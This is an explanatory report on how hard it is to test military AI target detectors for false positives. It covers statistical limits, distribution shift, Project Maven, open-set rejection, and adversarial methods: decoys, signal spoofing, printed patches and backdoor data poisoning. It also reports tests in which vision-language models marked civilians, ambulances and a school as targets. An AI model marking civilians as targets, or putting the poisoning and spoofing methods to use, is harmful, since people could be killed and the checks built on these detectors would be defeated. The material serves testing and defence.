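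Testers who count false alarms per hour or per square kilometre can use the same approximation if the false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate. After 300 hours without one, the 95% upper limit is about 3/300, or one false alarm per 100 hours. At that rate, 100 drones that each fly ten hours a day would produce an average of ten false alarms a day.

Test hours in easy surroundings also shouldn't count as evidence about performance in hard ones. Suppose a drone flies 300 hours without a false alarm, 290 of them over empty desert and ten over a city. The ten city hours support an upper limit of only about one false alarm every three hours there.

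### How far simulation can fill the gaps

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems estimates that weather, terrain, other traffic and enemy actions could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations. No live test can cover them all. A simulator can cover many more, including some too dangerous to stage. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommends synthetic data for situations in which real examples are scarce or too difficult to collect.

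A million simulated passes without an error would give an upper limit of about three in a million on the false-positive rate, but only in the simulator. The AI guidebook warns that a detector may depend on details that people do not notice and therefore leave out of the simulator. It might make no errors on computer-generated trucks because they lack the mud that confuses it on real ones. Small timing errors in sensor signals can also change how the whole system behaves.

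*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a way to estimate how much such doubts matter. It suggests estimating the chance that an assumption is wrong and, to be cautious, treating the system as certain to fail if it is. If testers see a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something important, their cautious estimate of the false-positive rate cannot fall below about 1%. If they argued that the detector would err only 10% of the time in that case, the minimum would drop to about 0.1%. More simulated passes would not lower this minimum, but live flights that test the simulator could.

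Live flights are best for checking a simulator in conditions that cause many errors. If the simulator predicts that the detector will wrongly mark 10% of trucks as targets at dusk, a few hundred live passes over different trucks can show whether that is roughly right. If it predicts one error in 100,000 at noon, no affordable flight programme could confirm it. Testers can only infer that a simulator that is right about dusk is probably right about noon. The AI guidebook cautions that current validation methods cannot justify this inference where there is no live data and the system's behaviour may change abruptly.

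Both guidebooks therefore call for simulation and live testing together, so that testers can correct the simulator where the results differ. Running the weapon's actual software in the simulator helps, but the government may not have bought the right to do so. The autonomy guidebook also recommends government-owned simulators, so that the weapon's maker does not control the conditions of its own test.

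Official policy has been slow to follow this advice. In December 2025, GAO found that Pentagon test policies for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely failed to provide for digital twins, which are detailed virtual copies of a real system. A month earlier, the Secretary of Defense had ordered the department to modernise its test facilities and reduce test oversight. GAO had not assessed the order's likely effects.

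### The argument that testing cannot prove very low rates

Engineers faced this problem in aviation long before they tested neural networks. Some aircraft systems must have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software for a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that only just met it would run for an average of about ten billion hours before failing. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one copy fail, or about 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

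Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from how a program improves as engineers remove faults. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs. But the last faults would appear so rarely that finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

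The second shortcut is to have several teams write separate versions of the program and use the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and their failures are unrelated, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But it is hard to show that the failures are unrelated. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would have if the failures were unrelated. Some inputs are harder than others, so separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones.

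A maker of targeting systems could make the same mistake by combining a camera detector and an infrared detector, each with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, and advertising a combined rate of one in a million. That figure assumes the detectors' errors are independent, but both could mistake a bus with a hot engine, half hidden by dust, for a troop carrier. To prove the combined rate without assuming independence, testers would need about three million error-free trials of the two detectors together.

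Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In their model, someone who starts with no relevant knowledge and watches a system work perfectly for t₀ hours should give it a t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t) chance of lasting another t hours without failure. After 1,000 perfect hours, it has only a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000. A maker's good record adds some confidence, but less than one might expect. If five earlier products all met their targets, then by similar reasoning the sixth has a 6/7 chance, or about 86%, of meeting its own.

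Few people would demand one-in-a-billion reliability from a target detector. Littlewood and Strigini point out that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because simple, cautious designs may leave them more exposed to the enemy. A well-funded test programme can demonstrate a false-positive rate below one in 1,000. The limit on what testing can prove becomes relevant when a system will examine civilians on a very large scale. If it will scan a million civilian vehicles and its users want no more than one false positive on average, they need a rate no higher than one in a million.

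A detector can process three million stored pictures fairly quickly, so computing would not be the obstacle. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that testers can prove very high reliability for a system that makes few decisions, if they can run those decisions much faster than in real life. Under their most favourable assumptions, testing a system that acts once a month would take 16 days. But testers must also establish the right answer each time, which often takes longer than running the software. For a target detector, they would need three million independent scenes with reliable labels.

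In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini rejected the idea that their earlier work had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and it changes as technology improves. Faster computers had already made much longer simulated tests possible. But errors in the software that runs these tests, or in the reference answers used to score them, could now matter more than the number of trials.

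### Using evidence from outside the test

Testers can respond to these limits by using earlier evidence. The autonomy guidebook recommends Bayesian statistics, which starts with an estimate based on that evidence and updates it with new results. Suppose an earlier version of a detector handled 2,000 independent non-targets without an error. If the new version is at least as good, 1,000 more error-free trials bring the upper limit on its false-positive rate to about 0.1%. Without the earlier results, reaching that limit would take nearly 3,000 error-free trials.

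The saving depends on how much of the old evidence still applies. If the testers count the 2,000 earlier trials as 500, the new limit is about 0.2%. They have no simple way to choose that number, since retraining can create errors that the old version never made. Littlewood and Strigini raise this problem for ordinary software, arguing that the harm from a bad repair has no upper bound and that only a long run without failures can show that the repair was sound.

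Prior evidence cannot make up for a very large shortfall in testing either. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone is willing to test a system for only 1,000 hours but wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million hours without failing. That conclusion follows only if the person more or less believed it before the test. A Bayesian analysis at least makes this belief explicit, so a sceptic can replace it with a more cautious one and see how the result changes.

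An assurance case combines different kinds of evidence in a written argument. It starts with a claim, such as "this drone will attack fewer than one in 10,000 of the civilian vehicles it passes", and divides it into smaller claims that testers can check. A trial of the detector might support a false-positive rate below one in 100. Another might show that a separate check lets through fewer than one in 100 of the detector's false positives. Multiplying the two rates supports the original claim only if the second trial used the kinds of vehicle that fool the detector, since these are also the hardest for the second check. The autonomy guidebook recommends assurance cases for many of the problems it describes, including the impossibility of testing every situation.

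This method lets a reviewer see and attack each assumption, but a long and expensive document can create more confidence than its evidence deserves. In a workshop talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) said that elaborate analyses claiming to show that accidents are extremely improbable "are so often wrong". He did not blame dishonesty, so honest authors are not a sufficient safeguard. An independent reviewer should have the time and access to look for evidence against the claim.

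Engineers can also design the wider system so that its software does not need such a low error rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a reactor needed more protection than that, its designers had to add a separate safety mechanism. A commander could restrict where an armed drone operates. The detector with a 1% false-positive rate marked about 100 civilian vehicles among the 10,000 vehicles it scanned on ordinary roads. On a stretch of front with only 100 civilian vehicles, it would mark about one. Testers could check separately whether the drone stays inside that area.

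## Do target detectors stay accurate when conditions change?

Even a very large test establishes a false-positive rate only for conditions like those in the test. A detector trained on pictures of tanks in summer fields may do badly in snow, even if its software hasn't changed. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. In the public evidence, a change of region, viewing angle or background often cuts accuracy by half or more. Most of these results report only accuracy, so they show that errors increase but not how many are false positives.

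| What changes | Effect on the image | A false positive that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing angle | From above, a tank's gun and tracks are harder to see | A flat-topped truck looks like a tank |
| Weather | Rain and fog blur outlines | A bus passes for a troop carrier |
| Season | Snow hides markings and changes the contrast with the ground | A snow-covered van looks like an armoured vehicle |
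| Sensor | A new camera has a different resolution and different noise | Specks of noise look like distant vehicles |
| Terrain | Rocks and trees replace open fields | A boulder has the shape of a parked truck |
| Type of vehicle | The model has no label for it | A combine harvester gets the label "tank" |

Some shifts happen too slowly for anyone to notice at first. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) cites dirt on a sensor and gradual changes in a landscape. An update to the sensor's software can also change the data. The chapter warns that models cannot reliably detect when data is unlike their training data.

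The way a classifier calculates its confidence helps explain this. Most classifiers compute a raw score for each class and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose a detector has only the labels tank, truck and car, and gives a combine harvester raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The usual conversion, called softmax, divides e⁴ by e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰, so the detector reports 94% confidence in "tank". If the harvester resembled all three classes much less, with scores of 1, −2 and −3, the confidence would still be 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The percentage measures how much better "tank" fits than the other labels, even if none fits well.

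### The Air Force recogniser of 2021

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental targeting program that became less accurate when its sensor data changed. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well with its first sensor, which viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

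The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result does not show which change reduced accuracy the most. The published account also does not give the number of images or a separate false-positive rate. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test.

No later result for this program appears to be public. The Air Force has since tested AI on a different task, proposing plans of attack. In 2025, a general told reporters that some of the AI's errors were subtle (Breaking Defense, 2025). His example, reported in TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover.

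### Project Maven against human analysts

The best-known accuracy figures for Project Maven come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces the report's opening, which describes a successful exercise in 2020. Software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

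According to the Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and Maven's accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Military Times describes the same data more broadly, reporting that accuracy on "objects" drops below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

If the figures count how many real tanks each side identified, they measure recall and can't be used to estimate false positives. They also include no result for soldiers in snow, who presumably do worse there too, so they don't show that people beat Maven by 54 percentage points in snow.

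Most of the newer evidence comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book by Kraus (2026), reports that early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30% success rate in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. In Ukraine, the software struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

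The same review gives the nearest thing to a public false-positive rate for Maven. Long after its deployment in Ukraine, the system made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. If it searched 100 square kilometres containing 20 tanks with 60% recall, it would find 12 tanks and make about 1,000 false detections, so only about one detection in 84 would be correct. This is only an illustration, because the false-detection rate and the recall figure may come from different software versions, image types or thresholds.

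Retraining helped adapt detection algorithms to the war in Ukraine. In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast, Manson says that the first algorithms used for Ukraine didn't work well for snow or tanks. The military gathered more satellite images and had companies improve the algorithms overnight, partly with pictures of the Russian column approaching Kyiv. Even imperfect software could detect things that people missed. In a test on recorded video, Maven detected a shepherd in less than a second, while the analyst had taken 40 seconds.

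Moving Maven's algorithms onto drones has gone less well. Manson says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the drones she investigated, although the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to different aircraft also contributed to the poor results, so distribution shift does not fully explain them.

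Better detection would not necessarily reduce deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the early use of AI in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

### When a classifier recognises the ground

Radar research offers more detail because the images are public and others can repeat the tests. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from radio echoes and works at night and through cloud. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard test set, MSTAR, which dates from the 1990s and contains images of ten vehicles, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, a truck and a bulldozer. Modern networks identify the vehicle correctly about 99% of the time under MSTAR's standard conditions.

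A network can achieve much of that score without seeing a vehicle. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central 96 × 96 pixels of each 128 × 128 image and trained a network on the surrounding ground. It still identified the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

A network can learn to recognize the background instead of the vehicle, because the training and test images share background patterns that differ from one vehicle to another. Researchers have known about this weakness for two decades. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) traced part of the problem to the brightness of each vehicle relative to the ground, which was similar in the training and test images. When they varied this ratio at random, the background mattered less, but large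 networks still relied on it.

Shaya also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of scene. The network was trained on two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, then tested on factory, urban and woodland scenes.

| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, held-out images from training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 96.8% | 22.8% |
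| Background only | 73.3% | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground | 98.5% | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In new scenes, the background misled the network, and hiding it raised accuracy by eight percentage points. But even with the background hidden, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 30.8% in new scenes, so stopping the network from relying on the background would solve only a small part of the problem. A second network, already trained on about 180,000 radar images, did no better, scoring 16.8% on whole images of new scenes.

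Testers can look for the shortcut by repeating Shaya's controls. They train one copy of the network on the background alone, with a blank square covering the vehicle, and another on the vehicle alone, then compare each copy's accuracy with chance. The square must be the same size in every image, or its size could reveal the vehicle. If vehicles are not centred, testers should train a third copy on the square's position alone, to check whether position is enough to identify the vehicle.

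A high background-only score proves that the clue exists, but not that a particular finished detector uses it. To check whether it does, testers must alter the images they give that detector. In one earlier MSTAR study that Shaya cites, removing the background from a trained classifier's images cut its accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as low as hiding the vehicle did. However, blank areas are also unfamiliar to the classifier, so placing the vehicle on a different real background is a fairer test. When another group tried this, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

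None of these experiments gives a false-positive rate for targets. Every image contains a vehicle, and the network only has to name it.

### New angles and missing vehicles

Shaya's next experiment isolates one of the changes that the Air Force test combined. The network was trained on radar images from one or more depression angles, which measure how steeply the radar points down, and then tested on images from other angles. Every version was trained on 230 images per vehicle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle had scored 83% to 89% when tested at that angle.

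Training on more angles did not improve accuracy when the total number of images stayed the same. At a test angle of 45 degrees, training only at 30 degrees gave 71% accuracy, while dividing the images between 15, 30 and 60 degrees gave 67%. A larger collection with plenty of images at every angle might improve accuracy.

Armed forces are unlikely to have images of every vehicle from every angle. To simulate this, Shaya gave the network images of 30 vehicles at the test angle and withheld images of the other ten at that angle.

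| Training angle → test angle | Accuracy if no vehicle has images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten withheld vehicles if 30 others have them | Withheld vehicles' images labelled as one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Adding images of other vehicles made the withheld ones harder to recognise. Shaya suggests that the network treated the steep view as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. The network's accuracy on those 30 was 69% even in the hardest case, so a user who tested only those vehicles could miss the problem.

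All 40 vehicles are civilian, so these mistakes are not false positives in the military sense. But a detector trained on steep views of tanks and only shallow views of buses could label buses as tanks. Enemy vehicles are hard to photograph from every side, which is one reason developers use synthetic images to fill gaps. Synthetic images differ from real radar images, though, and Shaya recommends checking that difference separately.

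### Can software reject what it does not recognise?

Shaya's network had to choose one of 40 names. Open-set recognition adds the option of "unknown". The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines the task as classifying known objects correctly while rejecting unknown ones. A simple method rejects an object if the model's highest confidence is below a threshold. Other methods measure how far an image's features are from those of the training examples.

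Researchers often set a system's threshold to accept 95% of familiar objects, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. *TriScore* (2026) compares methods for rejecting unfamiliar objects on four standard image sets. Three of the better methods accepted between 48% and 50% of unfamiliar objects on average, hardly an improvement on the simple confidence threshold, which accepted about 51%. The simple threshold's results ranged from 12% on handwritten digits to 70% on one set of small photographs.

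The methods look better on another common measure, AUROC, where they score about 84%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar object receives a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. A buyer who sees only that figure might not realise that the methods accept half the unfamiliar objects as familiar.

These are not military images, and the rates for vehicles could be higher or lower. At the same rates, a drone that encountered 1,000 vehicles of unfamiliar types would accept about 500 as familiar. It would label some of those as civilian, so not all would become false positives. A stricter threshold would reject more of the unfamiliar vehicles, but also more real targets.

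Average scores can also hide classes that a system recognises poorly. *GHOST* (2025) criticises evaluations of open-set recognition for overlooking differences between classes, and compares the best-recognised tenth of classes with the worst-recognised tenth. Weapon testers should likewise report results separately for each type of unfamiliar object, such as how often the system accepts an unknown ambulance and how often it accepts an unknown tractor.

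### General vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text and answer in words, so a user can ask one to find targets without training a special detector. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes tests of such models on mostly synthetic drone images and on real satellite images of Minab. In the drone images, models often marked civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers.

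The company tested 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school as a target in 69% of 32 trials. Three OpenAI models never marked it under the same instructions, but marked it in 28% to 41% of trials when the testers presented the task differently. A model that declines the task also marks nothing, so a score of zero does not prove that it recognised a school.

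All the trials concern one school, so these percentages measure how consistently a model makes one mistake. Measuring a general false-positive rate would require trials on many different schools, clinics and houses. Vals AI states that it did not evaluate targeting accuracy.

The company considered general models impractical for live targeting because they respond too slowly and need more computing power than a drone can carry. It warned that people could still use them to label footage for training smaller detectors, which could then learn the same mistakes.

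Some researchers are trying to run vision-language models on board the machine. *Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (Barkley, George and Barati Farimani, 2026) uses a fast detector to propose targets and a small vision-language model to check them, without training either on labelled military images. The check could remove many false positives if the two models make different mistakes. But the evaluation used 55 synthetic videos, which cannot show how the system would perform in real smoke or with a dirty lens.

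Accounts differ on what language models do in actual operations. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that American forces used them to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, and argues for testing such systems under the conditions in which they are used. Manson says the models sped up decisions but did not find targets in images. Testers would need to know which account is right before designing a realistic test.

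### What an independent tester can do

A tester should first report separate rates for each condition, such as fog or snow, and for each kind of object. At a 2022 workshop, Jane Pinelis of the Pentagon's AI office described several other useful checks, according to the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023). They include comparing laboratory results with performance in a new environment, adding natural disturbances to images, and measuring how far new data is from the training data. Pinelis also favoured small, frequent tests in many settings over one large test at the end.

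Conditions also need to be tested in combination, because a detector may handle snow and a steep viewing angle separately but fail when they occur together. Five terrains, four seasons, four viewing angles, three kinds of weather and two sensors make 480 combinations. Showing a false-positive rate below 1% in each would take 299 error-free trials per combination, or about 143,500 in all. However, 20 carefully chosen combinations can include every pair of conditions at least once. Testers could start with those, then use most of their remaining trials on the combinations that caused errors and those that users expect to encounter most often.

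Testers should also include vehicles that resemble targets but that the developer left out of training. They should test deliberate disguises separately.

The report should then state the envelope, the range of conditions within which the results hold. For example, it might certify a false-positive rate below 1% for buses and trucks on snow-free farmland, in dry weather, with one model of infrared camera pointed down at 30 to 45 degrees. It should make no claim about performance outside that range. The envelope should also include the versions of the detector and the sensor software.

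Users can enforce part of the envelope automatically. The aircraft's instruments record the viewing angle, so Shaya proposes comparing it with the nearest training angle for each vehicle the software might identify, and sending the image to an analyst if the difference is large. Maps and weather reports can help with terrain and snow. But no instrument shows whether a vehicle is of a type the detector was not trained on, and rejection software may miss half of such vehicles. Commanders would have to reduce that risk by keeping the weapon away from places where unfamiliar civilian vehicles are likely.

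## Can an enemy cause false positives on purpose?

An enemy can confuse a detector on purpose, just as snow and odd viewing angles confuse it by accident. In war, forces have fired real weapons at dummy tanks and other decoys. Researchers have used printed patterns, false sensor signals and tampered training data to make detectors report objects that do not exist. But most of those tests involved stored images, driving software or household objects, and there is no public false-positive rate for such an attack on a military system in service.

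### Hiding a target or inventing one

An enemy who interferes with a detector may want it to miss a real tank (a false negative) or to mark a dummy tank or a bus as a target (a false positive).

The best-known story about fooling military AI is about hiding. Paul Scharre tells it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises it. Engineers on a DARPA project spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor and touch it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two approached under a cardboard box, giggling as they went, and one held a fir tree in front of him. The system detected none of the eight.

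The Marines found gaps in the software's training without any knowledge of the software. But they made only eight attempts, and even if these had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to 31%. Scharre also cautioned that the test did not represent what AI could do by 2023. The test did not measure false positives, since nobody tried to make the detector report a person who was not there.

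Much of the published research focuses on attacks that hide real objects. A large part of it concerns self-driving cars, and according to *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026), researchers consider hiding a real obstacle more dangerous than creating a false one because it is more likely to cause a fatal crash. For a weapon used near a town, creating a false target may be more dangerous than hiding a real one.

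High success rates at hiding objects therefore cannot be used to estimate false-positive rates. An attacker only has to push an object's score below the threshold to hide it, but to invent a target he has to make the detector report the right type of object, at a believable size and in a believable place. For example, a weapon designed to attack tanks would ignore a pattern that its detector classified as a kite.

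### Decoys in Kosovo and Ukraine

A decoy is an object of little value that resembles a valuable one. An enemy who knows roughly how the real object looks to the other side's sensors can make one without access to the detector. Decoys are therefore the simplest way to cause false positives, and they have been used in war longer than any other method.

Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks, guns and bridges when NATO bombed them in Kosovo in 1999. That September, General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, presented an official assessment that counted 974 successful strikes on tanks, armoured carriers, guns and other vehicles, and 25 on decoys. On those figures, decoys were about 2.5% of what NATO hit. *The Kosovo Cover-Up*, a May 2000 Newsweek article by John Barry and Evan Thomas, disputed the number of real hits, reporting that Air Force investigators had found evidence on the ground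 for only 58 of 744 strikes that NATO had considered confirmed.

If the number of real hits was nearer 58, the 25 decoys would be about 30% of the total. This is a rough upper figure, because the two counts cover different strikes and rely on different kinds of proof. Yugoslav troops also had time to remove damaged vehicles. Pilots chose these targets, often from above 15,000 feet, so neither percentage measures how well software would do.

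The figures from Ukraine are less complete. In August 2022 John Hudson of the Washington Post reported that dummy versions of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. The number came from a Ukrainian official, who had a reason to advertise the decoys' success. But an American diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent, which suggests that Russian forces were counting some false positives as kills. Nobody has published how many dummies Russian drone crews saw and ignored, so a false-positive rate cannot be calculated from these reports.

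Russia uses decoys too. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that more than half of the drones flying at Ukraine were unarmed. Air-defence crews that shoot at the unarmed ones use up ammunition meant for armed drones.

A strike on a decoy does little harm only if nobody is near it. A missile fired at a dummy launcher beside a block of flats can kill residents, so a test report should record what was near each decoy that the system marked.

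### False signals

Some systems identify a target by what it transmits. An enemy who imitates that signal needs to know its format, but not how the targeting software works. Ships, for example, broadcast their name and position over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which does not verify the sender. In June 2021, false AIS tracks showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen approaching Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa. Software that relied on AIS alone would have placed two warships where there were none. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who works with the monitoring groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, found false tracks for nearly 100 warships that year, partly by comparing the broadcasts with satellite images.

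Sensor spoofing feeds false measurements into a sensor. Most public experiments concern LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses and is common on self-driving cars. An attacker needs to know the type of sensor and usually needs a clear line of sight to it, but may not need the detector's weights. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, cites an earlier experiment in which injected laser points produced false detections at rates of 51% to 98% on two detectors.

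In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), researchers used mirrors to make driving software report an obstacle that did not exist. The detector gave it a low confidence score and the label "unknown", but the rest of the software still treated it as a real obstacle. A weapon could have the same fault if its detector passes on a doubtful detection without flagging it as uncertain. Testers can check for this by following low-confidence detections through every later step, including what appears on the operator's screen.

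The rates from driving research may be too high for aircraft. A drone that arrives high above the ground from an unknown direction would be harder to aim at than a car, which passes close to the roadside at a predictable height. Armed forces have used jammers for decades to create false radar echoes, but they rarely publish trial results.

### Printed patterns, on screen and outdoors

A printed pattern can make a detector report an object where a person sees only a coloured poster. Researchers usually design these patterns by adjusting them against a copy of the detector until the false object's score rises. The patterns work much better in computer tests than outdoors.

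*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) is the largest public test of patterns built to cause false positives. The researchers work at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the American government. They made 60 patterns to fool three common detectors, each meant to be detected as one of ten everyday categories, such as a bottle, a suitcase or a person. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 photos of the printed patterns in public places, from many angles and distances.

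The patterns made the detectors report some false object in 65% to 77% of digital tests but only 17% to 38% of photos. They produced the intended object much less often, in 9% to 27% of digital tests and 2% to 11% of photos. Many of the other errors would be harmless in a weapon. For example, the detectors often reported square patterns as kites and round ones as doughnuts.

Knowing the detector helped a great deal. Patterns built against Faster R-CNN, one of the three detectors, made it report the intended object 50% of the time on screen and 17% of the time in photos. Against another detector, SSD, the same patterns worked 4% and 0% of the time. An enemy who has recovered a crashed drone and copied its software therefore has a large advantage over one who has to guess.

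*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the test closest to a military one. Most of the team came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They named two goals for the attacker, creating decoys and camouflaging real vehicles. For the test, they filmed a Jeep from a drone in the California desert, mostly from 400 feet. Their patterns caused many false detections on stored images, but the team found no frame in 22 videos in which a printed pattern worked.

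Close-up phone pictures of the same prints did fool the detectors, so the printing was probably not the problem. The team suspected that scale was. In a digital check, shrinking a pattern by about a tenth removed its effect, and a drone's distance from the ground changes by far more than that. But the team had little computing power and prepared only one pattern to tolerate changes in size, whereas the MITRE patterns were all designed for a wide range of sizes. The failure shows that these attacks are difficult from the air, but a well-funded enemy might still succeed.

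In *Spatially Consistent 3D Universal Adversarial Objects for BEV Detectors* (2025), researchers placed a patterned physical object beside a parked car, and a driving system's detector reported two cars instead of one. A plain grey object of the same shape in the same place did not have this effect, so the pattern caused the error. The test was a proof of concept, and the paper gives no success rate.

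| Test | Aim | Success on screen | Success outdoors or in photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braunegg and colleagues, any object | Invent | 65–77% | 17–38% |
| Braunegg and colleagues, intended object | Invent | 9–27% | 2–11% |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Invent or hide | Many false detections | None in 22 videos |

Digital tests can even rank attacks in the wrong order, so a red team that takes only its best digital design to the range may bring the weaker one. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patterns placed on a car with patterns placed around it, both meant to hide the car from above. In digital tests, the patterns around the car worked best, cutting the detector's score by 86%. In physical tests from about 40 metres, which Woo and Lee credit to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, patterns on the car worked better.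 They reduced the score to between 20% and 34% of its normal value, compared with 43% to 75% for patterns around the car.

Woo and Lee also tried a random pattern as a control. Placed on the car, it lowered the detector's average precision, a common accuracy score, from 56% to 20%, while the carefully designed pattern lowered it to 6%. Most of the drop therefore came from covering part of the car with anything. The organisers of the invented drone exercise put plain covers on the other trucks for this reason.

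### Poisoned training data

An enemy who can change a model's training data can train it to make false positives, so he does not have to fool it later with a specially designed pattern. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until a trigger chosen by the enemy appears in the scene. The enemy needs access to the data, perhaps through a public image collection, a supplier or the pictures an army gathers for retraining, but he may not need to know the finished model.

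*BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, demonstrated a backdoor in a traffic-sign detector. The altered detector read ordinary signs about as well as an unaltered one, but it mistook more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker for speed-limit signs. It also misread a photograph of a real stop sign with a sticker, though one photograph is little evidence of how reliably the attack works outdoors. A backdoor in a targeting system could similarly make it classify a bus as a troop carrier when the bus carries a certain mark.

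Ordinary test pictures would not contain the backdoor's trigger, and the National Academies concluded that testers cannot try every possible trigger. Even a search through 20 shapes, 10 colours and 50 positions would require 10,000 versions of each picture, and could still miss the real trigger. The National Academies committee recommended restricting access to the data and monitoring the model while it runs. Testers can plant a backdoor in a copy of the model, trigger it, and check whether the monitor detects it. This would test the monitor only against the kind of failure the testers thought of.

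An enemy can reach the data without breaking into a network. The National Academies also warned that an enemy could use camouflage and deception to corrupt the pictures and labels an armed force collects in the field. If analysts label dummy launchers as real ones, for instance, the next version of the detector will learn to mark dummies as launchers.

### Defences, and attackers who know about them

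Combining sensors may help, since a dummy tank that passes for a real one on camera may not pass on a thermal sensor, but the benefit depends on how the system combines them. Suppose a decoy passes for a real tank on camera 40% of the time and on the thermal sensor 30% of the time, and that these errors are unrelated. If the system marks a target only when both sensors detect a tank, the decoy succeeds 12% of the time. If detection by either sensor is enough, it succeeds 58% of the time.

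The stricter rule makes the system miss more real tanks. If each sensor independently finds 90% of them, the two agree on only 81%. The enemy can also hide a tank by defeating just one sensor. Testers therefore need to try to cause false negatives as well as false positives before they call the system robust.

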